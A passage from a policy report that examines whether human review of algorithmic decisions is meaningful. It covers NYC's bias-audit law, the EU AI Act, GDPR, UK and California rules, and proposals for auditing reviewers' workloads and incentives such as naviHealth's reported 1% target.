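The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies published the results. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department had caught about 6% of them. All 32 companies had published an audit, so the reviews couldn't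 identify employers that had failed to publish a required one.

The Comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the calls never reached the department. Hotline staff told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

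The Comptroller's staff used test complaints, which are much like seeded cases. They also checked the same 32 companies again, which resembles a re-review, though they may have known what the city had decided. They found that the city's reviewers had not used the department's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and the department cited limited resources. Nobody varied the reviewers' workload, so we can't tell from the audit how many more problems a larger team would have caught. Still, the state learned more about missed errors by testing the people responsible for finding them than it could have from impact ratios.

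The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance because the department relies mainly on complaints, and most of the test complaints were misrouted. It also asks complainants to name the tool and explain the suspected violation. An applicant who never received a notice may not know that a tool was used, and even one who did can't see how much weight the recruiter gave its score.

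The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, consult technical experts, and make more use of interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documents. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations fully. Wright and colleagues had thought the law didn't let the department investigate on its own initiative. But according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the city rarely uses it.

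### Enforcement in 2026

The law was still in effect in August 2026, when the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) described it as one of several state and local efforts to regulate AI in employment. The department now has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the department's bigger budget, larger staff and new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

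It is unclear whether any of this has led to a fine under Local Law 144, or whether the city has amended its rules. When Gerchick and colleagues wrote in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action, and the Comptroller's audit described such actions as rare. The city has ordered a study of how algorithmic and automated employment decision tools affect employees, under the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026). More analysts could find more faulty bias audits, but to find employers that have wrongly exempted themselves, they would need to look at how recruiters work.

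### Is a narrow audit better than none?

Outsiders can check a narrow audit. Because the rules fix the formula, Gerchick and colleagues could tell that 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most successful one. They also found selection rates that didn't match the counts in the same table. Outsiders couldn't find errors like these in an employer's assurance that a human reviews every decision.

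The law may also have made some employers more careful. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but think its most promising effect is to make employers measure outcomes, discuss how they use their tools and consider whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. It is unknown whether stopping reduced discrimination, because recruiters may be more biased without the tool than the tool itself, and employers don't have to publish impact ratios for decisions made without one.

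This is a good defence of the law as a limited check for differences between groups, but the defence fails when companies treat the audit as proof that their hiring is fair. One vendor wrote that its audit had made sure its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently didn't report how many applicants were in each group.

The record does not show that auditing employers would have worked better, because the city never required it. An employer that can exempt itself from a bias audit could exempt itself from a staffing audit in the same way. It could also withhold embarrassing data on recruiters' caseloads as easily as it withholds embarrassing impact ratios. A law that examined recruiters' working conditions would therefore need to base coverage on what the software does and require employers to file the results with the regulator.

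The department could try a small version without a new law, since it has already promised to use interviews and demonstrations. It could choose a few employers that say they are exempt, pick a random day from the past year, and ask the recruiters to show which applications they opened and what they did with the rest. If they opened only the top tenth, the employer probably needed a bias audit after all. The department would also learn how many applicants the tool had rejected without anyone checking its decisions.

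## What do oversight laws and sociotechnical audit proposals ask of deployers?

New York's law lets employers judge for themselves how much their recruiters rely on a tool. The EU's AI Act goes further and sets conditions for the people who oversee AI. Data-protection law in the EU and the UK also gives people extra rights when no human took a real part in a decision about them. But neither mentions performance targets or bonuses. A regulator would have to rely on general words such as "authority", "support" and "meaningful" to act against a rule like naviHealth's, which reportedly told staff to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of a predicted length.

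### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest duties cover high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, and the pricing of life and health insurance. Software that a private insurer uses only to assess claims generally does not count as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The provider can build safeguards into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For software that recognises people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions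 for police and border authorities. The article sets no other minimum number of reviewers and doesn't limit how many matches each reviewer handles.

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's main duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If it controls the system's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months. It must also cooperate with the authorities.

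Article 26 requires human reviewers to have authority and support, but it defines neither term. On a natural reading, a reviewer has little authority if they risk dismissal for overriding the system often, and little support if they have two minutes for a forty-page file. The article also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, and a company could cite that freedom to defend its caseloads.

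The provider could settle the matter by setting a workload limit in its instructions. If the limit were 40 files a day per reviewer, a deployer that assigned 200 would be breaking a specific rule. But a deployer that followed the limit would need five times as many reviewers as one assigning 200, so the limit would make the provider's product look more expensive than a competitor's.

The duty to keep logs is also limited. An authority that arrives a year after a deployer introduces a new target may find no logs from before the change. Under the Act, only remote biometric identification systems must log who checked a result. Other systems may record each recommendation without recording who accepted it or how long they took.

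### When the duties start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring and credit tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

If a system is already on the market or in use on the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Suppose a bank starts using a lending model in November 2027 and the next year orders its loan officers to agree with it in 97% of cases. Article 26 probably wouldn't apply, because the bank has changed how people use the model but not the model's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

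The amendments also weaken a separate duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees knew enough about AI, but now only have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. This change may matter less than it seems, since physicians in the Pakistani trial still did worse when some of the advice was wrong, despite 20 hours of AI training.

Other amendments could help auditors. The European Commission must now issue guidelines on Article 26, and it could use them to explain that "support" includes time and that "authority" excludes penalties for reasonable overrides. The Commission's AI Office must also produce a questionnaire for the fundamental rights assessments that public bodies, and some lenders and insurers, must complete before using a high-risk system. The office could ask how many cases each reviewer will handle in a day and which figures managers will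 use to judge reviewers. Deployers could answer both questions easily, and the answers would be specific enough for an authority to disprove if they were false.

### Who is responsible for automation bias?

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They argue that the Act divides responsibility for this bias badly. Only the provider has an explicit duty to make reviewers aware of it, and a provider may decide that a warning in the manual is enough. But the bias occurs in the deployer's office, and the deployer controls the workload, training and working environment that contribute to it.

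They propose reading the two articles together, so that deployers, to the extent they control the causes of automation bias, must also make reviewers aware of it. This reading is plausible, but no court has yet adopted it. They acknowledge that awareness is a poor goal, because some effective measures don't produce it. A lighter caseload, for example, can help a reviewer catch more errors without making them more aware of automation bias. The rushed office in the first section could also show its staff a film about automation bias without reducing their workload of two hundred files a day.

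Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that an authority could easily prove a breach. A legal case often concerns one decision, which rarely shows that a reviewer was biased. They think testing a whole oversight process by experiment would probably cost too much, and in some cases nobody knows the right answer. The remaining option is expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers knew about automation bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

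Their estimate of the cost seems too pessimistic for large deployers. On the assumptions in the fifth section, a re-review and a test with seeded cases would take about five weeks of one expert's time. More importantly, an authority may not have to prove bias, which is a mental state and much harder to prove than a written target. If a manager disciplined reviewers for departing from the AI too often, the warning letters are evidence that the reviewers lacked authority, whatever they were thinking.

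A provider can also avoid the high-risk rules by assessing its own system as posing no significant risk, for example because it only supports a person's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a tool even if its provider meant it only as support. The exemption is narrower than this criticism implies, because it never covers a system that profiles people, so many tools that score applicants or patients would remain high-risk. The objection still holds for tools that summarise documents or prepare files, where a reviewer may rely on the summary even if the software scores no one.

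Their main remedy is for technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. This would keep the standards up to date, but the research on pay and accountability is so mixed that a deployer could cite some of it to support almost any arrangement. Requiring deployers to measure how many errors reviewers catch would leave less room for argument.

### Who could demand the records?

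National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, will supervise most deployers under the AI Act, while financial supervisors will often do so for banks. Both can demand documents and carry out inspections. They should be able to obtain targets and rosters if these records show whether reviewers have authority and support, though a deployer might dispute this.

The European Union also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for some systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model. The Office's officials can enter a company's premises, examine its books and ask staff for explanations. But the Office has sole responsibility for deployers only if they belong to the same business as the provider. If an employer buys a hiring tool from the company that built the model, the AI Office supervises the seller and a national authority supervises the employer. They would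 need to share evidence, because the AI Office would have the evidence about the model's errors, while the national authority would have the evidence about the people meant to catch them.

Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents created or kept under the Act. If necessary, the market surveillance authority requests them from the deployer. A deployer writes its bonus plan for other reasons, so it could argue that these authorities have no right to see the plan.

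The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is less well known but more direct. It requires companies that organise work through apps, such as delivery and taxi services, to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions about their workers, and to give those people the authority to override the decisions. It also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job, so firing someone for overriding the software too often would be hard to defend. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. These protections cover only the people who oversee decisions about platform workers, but the AI Act could use the same wording for every reviewer.

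### When is human review meaningful under EU law?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Involving an employee may take a decision outside Article 22, but only if the employee really contributes to it.

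The EU's Court of Justice considered this in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. In Laux and Ruschemeier's reading of the judgment, the test is whether the final decision was decisively based on the score, even if the lender's employee had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a deployer could meet its duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. A target for keeping stays close to their predicted length would be strong evidence of automated decision-making, because if staff can hardly change the length of a stay, the prediction in effect determines it.

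Laux and Ruschemeier think it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision. A Dutch case suggests that this difficulty can count against the company. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown the staff's involvement to be much more than symbolic. Uber had to show that the review was real, so the drivers didn't have to establish how long anyone had spent on their files.

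The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adopts four conditions for real review from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system and "fitting intentions". The EDPS attributes intentions partly to the organisation's time limits, cost limits and profit targets. naviHealth's coordinators could have had the software, the information and the formal right to depart from a prediction, and still failed the fourth condition because their jobs depended on staying close to it.

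An organisation can also take away staff's freedom to override a system without changing its written rules. In Poland, job-centre clerks could formally correct a profiling tool, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited corrections because they feared scrutiny from above. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests that the deployer presume the system is making the decisions and organise oversight accordingly. This is a sensible default because it places the burden on the organisation that has the records. But the EDPS states that its paper does not interpret the law, so ignoring the paper is not in itself illegal.

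The Dutch Data Protection Authority's guidelines, including the advice on review times discussed earlier, are also not binding. They cover the reviewers, the technology, the work process and governance, so an authority that followed them would examine the time pressure on reviewers as well as the interface they use.

Under the GDPR, national regulators can order a company to provide any information they need for their work, and can enter its premises. That information should include bonus plans and rosters when the company claims that a person made a decision. No regulator seems to have published a case in which it used reviewers' targets to check such a claim. The closest examples may be from Italy, where the data-protection authority inspected the food delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo and fined them in 2021 over the software that managed their riders, although the riders were not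 responsible for checking the software's decisions.

### The UK: clear advice and a weaker penalty

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office has given the most specific advice on incentives. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises its early position that reviewers should be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding the system. An organisation's regular risk reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they really assessed its output, because the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. The ICO added that reviewers need the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation. Its later audit guidance advises organisations to log overrides and keep caseloads manageable.

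naviHealth's target would clearly fail this standard because it penalises departures from the prediction, which the advice warns against. But an organisation has to be careful when applying the part about routine agreement, because good reviewers will also routinely agree with an accurate AI. The log should record what the reviewer opened and considered as well as their answer.

The consequences have become less severe under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets companies make solely automated decisions with significant effects on people in more circumstances, although restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records. Companies must tell people about these decisions, let them comment on and contest them, and provide human intervention. The Act's data-protection provisions are all in force, according to the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including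 profiling*.

Employers can therefore keep real human review or, as the ICO explains, make decisions without meaningful human involvement and apply these safeguards. The second option lets a company be honest that it has no time to review 10,000 job applications and assign its staff to the ones people challenge. But those staff may also have heavy caseloads and a manager who dislikes reversals, and people who never learn why they were rejected are unlikely to complain. An auditor should also examine the working conditions of the staff who hear challenges.

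The definition of a solely automated decision still matters because only those decisions trigger the safeguards. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft of its new guidance, defines them as decisions without meaningful human involvement. EPIC, an American privacy group, objected in comments on draft ICO guidance that such a narrow scope leaves a loophole if a person merely presses a button while the software makes all the meaningful decisions. The word "meaningful" should close that loophole in principle, but it will do so in practice only if someone checks what the person pressing the button had time to read.

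The ICO has started to check whether managers really take part in decisions. According to Keystone Law (2026), it spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were likely to be relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. These findings do not cover how employers judged or paid their managers.

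The regulator could go further, because it can demand documents and inspect an organisation, and the 2025 Act also lets it require current and former employees to attend interviews when it suspects a breach. Interviews would be useful here, because former employees revealed naviHealth's target. The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*. Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later in the year and a statutory code of practice after that. The code would be a good place to tell organisations to record every target that applies to reviewers.

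### California's three conditions

In September 2025, California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decision-making technology. They cover its use in significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. A covered business must tell people about the technology before using it, explain its decisions on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Businesses that already use the technology for these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

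The rules apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business can show that a human was involved if that person meets all of these conditions:

- they know how to interpret and use the output
- they review the output and any other relevant information
- they have the authority to change the decision based on their analysis.

The second condition requires more than a signature, because a doctor who refused a claim in one second could not have reviewed the relevant information. The third might rule out naviHealth's target, if a regulator accepted that staff don't really have authority to change a decision when doing so could cost them their jobs. But none of the conditions specifically addresses time, pay or discipline, so a company could claim to comply by pointing to a policy that lets reviewers change any decision.

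As with Local Law 144, the business first judges whether the rules apply to it. Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, which would have included many tools whose users make the final decision. The agency dropped that provision after businesses objected that the rules were too broad. The state's privacy law also exempts much of the data that health insurers and banks hold under other laws, so the rules would not cover many of the deployers discussed in earlier sections.

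Where the rules do apply, the agency can audit a business without warning, subpoena records and demand the business's risk assessment within 30 days. Separate state rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. That is eight times the AI Act's six-month minimum, and long enough to compare decisions before and after a new target takes effect.

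| Rules | Could an authority obtain targets, staffing figures and logs? | Has one done so for reviewers of AI? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, if they show whether reviewers have authority and support | No, because the duties have not started |
| GDPR | Yes, if it needs them to decide whether a person really took part | Apparently not, though regulators have inspected software that manages workers |
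| UK data-protection law | Yes, and it can interview current and former staff when it suspects a breach | The ICO has examined how hiring managers take part, but apparently has not published their targets or caseloads |
| California's privacy rules | Yes, through audits and subpoenas, for businesses and data the law covers | Apparently not, and existing users have until January 2027 to comply |

### Auditing the users as well as the algorithm

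Access to records doesn't help an authority much if it doesn't know what to look for. Researchers have proposed sociotechnical audits, which examine people, their work and the technology together because each affects the others.

In 2023, Lam, Pandit and colleagues set out the idea in *Sociotechnical Audits*. An ordinary algorithm audit varies the inputs to a system and records the outputs. They added a second experiment that varied what the algorithm showed people and recorded their responses. They tested the method on targeted advertising, using browser software that collected, and could replace, the adverts each participant saw.

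The study lasted two weeks and had 244 paid volunteers. In the first week, the researchers recorded the participants' normal adverts. In the second, they randomly paired participants and swapped all the adverts within each pair. Throughout, they measured views and clicks, whether participants recognised the adverts, how interesting they found them and whether they felt represented by them. They collected more than 500,000 adverts.

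Targeted adverts performed better with the people they were meant for. But participants began to get used to their partner's adverts within a week, so some of the apparent benefit of targeting may come from repeated exposure. An audit of the algorithm alone could not have found this. The finding also suggests that auditors should follow reviewers for longer than a day, since people may respond differently to an AI once they are used to it.

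An auditor could adapt the design to naviHealth's coordinators. Suppose two groups read the same fictitious patient's file, but one sees a predicted stay of 14 days and the other sees 20. If the first group recommends about 14 days and the second about 20, both are relying heavily on the prediction, but the auditor still wouldn't know why. The coordinators might trust the software, lack the time to disagree or fear for their jobs. A cluster of answers within 1% of the prediction would strongly suggest a rule requiring them to stay close to it, since people judging freely would be unlikely to match it so closely.

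In an office, the method would also require the employer's permission. Lam and colleagues didn't need the advertising companies' cooperation because volunteers installed the software on their own computers, but a coordinator would have to install it on the employer's system. The coordinator might also not feel free to refuse if the employer asked them to take part.

### Internal audits and audits in layers

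*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes a process for a company's own auditors. The auditors first define the audit's scope and the system's intended use, then map and interview the people involved. They collect documents, test the system, and finally decide whether its risks are acceptable and what to change. The process is mainly for developers who want to find problems before launch.

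Internal auditors have by far the best access. At naviHealth they could have read the coordinators' targets on the company's own network, and the interviews might have led them to look. But a review before launch would have missed the target, because the company reportedly introduced it years after it began using the software. The auditors would also have been reporting to the company that set the target. Raji and colleagues recognise that internal auditors share their organisation's interests, and see internal audits as a complement to outside ones. A deployer could repeat the audit whenever it changes a target, and let the auditors report to the board instead of the managers responsible for output.

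*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three kinds of audit. A governance audit examines the company that develops a language model, including its procedures and who is responsible for what. A model audit tests the model before release. An application audit examines how well a product built on the model works and how it affects people over time. The findings of each audit inform the others, so an auditor who finds a weakness in the model can check how a product deals with it.

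Audits of an AI developer and its product might still miss the bonus plan of an employer that buys the product, because the plan is not part of the developer's governance, the model or the product's design. An application audit might detect the plan's effects, such as patients leaving care too early, without finding the cause. naviHealth is a less clear-cut case because it owned the software and employed the coordinators, so an auditor could have examined both together. The obvious improvement is to add a governance audit of the deployer, starting with how it judges, pays and staffs its reviewers.

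More recent proposals focus more on the workplace. The EDPS recommends regular external audits of human oversight. The auditors would examine how uncritically reviewers rely on the system, whether they should record their own answer before seeing its output, whether they have enough time and information, and whether the organisation's culture encourages them to challenge it. An auditor who followed this list at naviHealth would probably have noticed how closely stays matched the predictions and asked why. In the same paper, the EDPS partly blames performance targets for the failure of oversight in Australia's Robodebt scheme, but its list doesn't include targets or pay, and "culture" is too vague to cover them.

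The EDPS also describes Laux's idea of institutionalised distrust, which builds oversight on the assumption that people may be biased or act in their own interest. An organisation would have to justify its system in writing, rotate the people who supervise it, involve several people in decisions, limit each body's powers, let those affected go to court, and publish the results of tests of its human oversight. Publishing test results would help most, because it could reveal that reviewers rarely catch errors even if the organisation never mentioned a target. Involving several people would help less, because two coordinators with the same 1% target would probably agree, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

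Two proposals from 2026 could have shown signs of the problem at naviHealth, though not necessarily its cause. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* includes audits of how users trust and respond to recommendations, which could reveal that the coordinators relied on them but not who required them to. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* would have developers report the share of seeded flaws that their reviewers miss. A high miss rate at naviHealth would have been a good reason to look for a cause.

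| Proposal | Access and independence | Part played by staff | Would it have found the 1% target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | Independent, but needs the employer's permission to work inside an office | They take part in an experiment | It would probably find the reliance, but not the rule |
| Raji and colleagues | Excellent access, little independence | Auditors interview them | Possibly, if the company repeated the audit after launch |
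| Mökander and colleagues | Depends on who commissions each layer | Not central to the design | Only if the governance audit covered the deployer |
| EDPS | External auditors, who would need access to staff and records | Auditors assess their time, training and culture | Probably, if the auditor asked how managers judge staff |

### Staff who can speak safely

In most of these proposals, auditors observe or interview staff. Giving staff a larger role would help, because they know about targets before any auditor does. Reviewers or their representatives could suggest which records to request and check whether the auditor's description of the work is accurate. In Germany, elected works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' performance. A manager who wanted software to track how often each reviewer agrees with the AI would usually have to negotiate with the council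 first, and the council could warn an auditor.

None of the audit designs in the table makes whistleblower protection central. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive protects current and former workers from retaliation when they report breaches of certain laws, which now include the AI Act. But an employee who reports an impossible caseload before December 2027 may not be reporting a breach of the Act, because the deployer's duties under Article 26 do not start until then. The employee would have a stronger claim to protection if they reported that the company falsely claims human review, since the directive also covers data protection.

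An auditor can reduce the risk to staff by not telling the deployer whom they interview, and by including enough former staff. A former coordinator can describe a target without fear of losing the job. Once the auditor knows the target exists, they can ask the deployer for the appraisal form and cite it as evidence, so that no finding depends on a person the company could identify.
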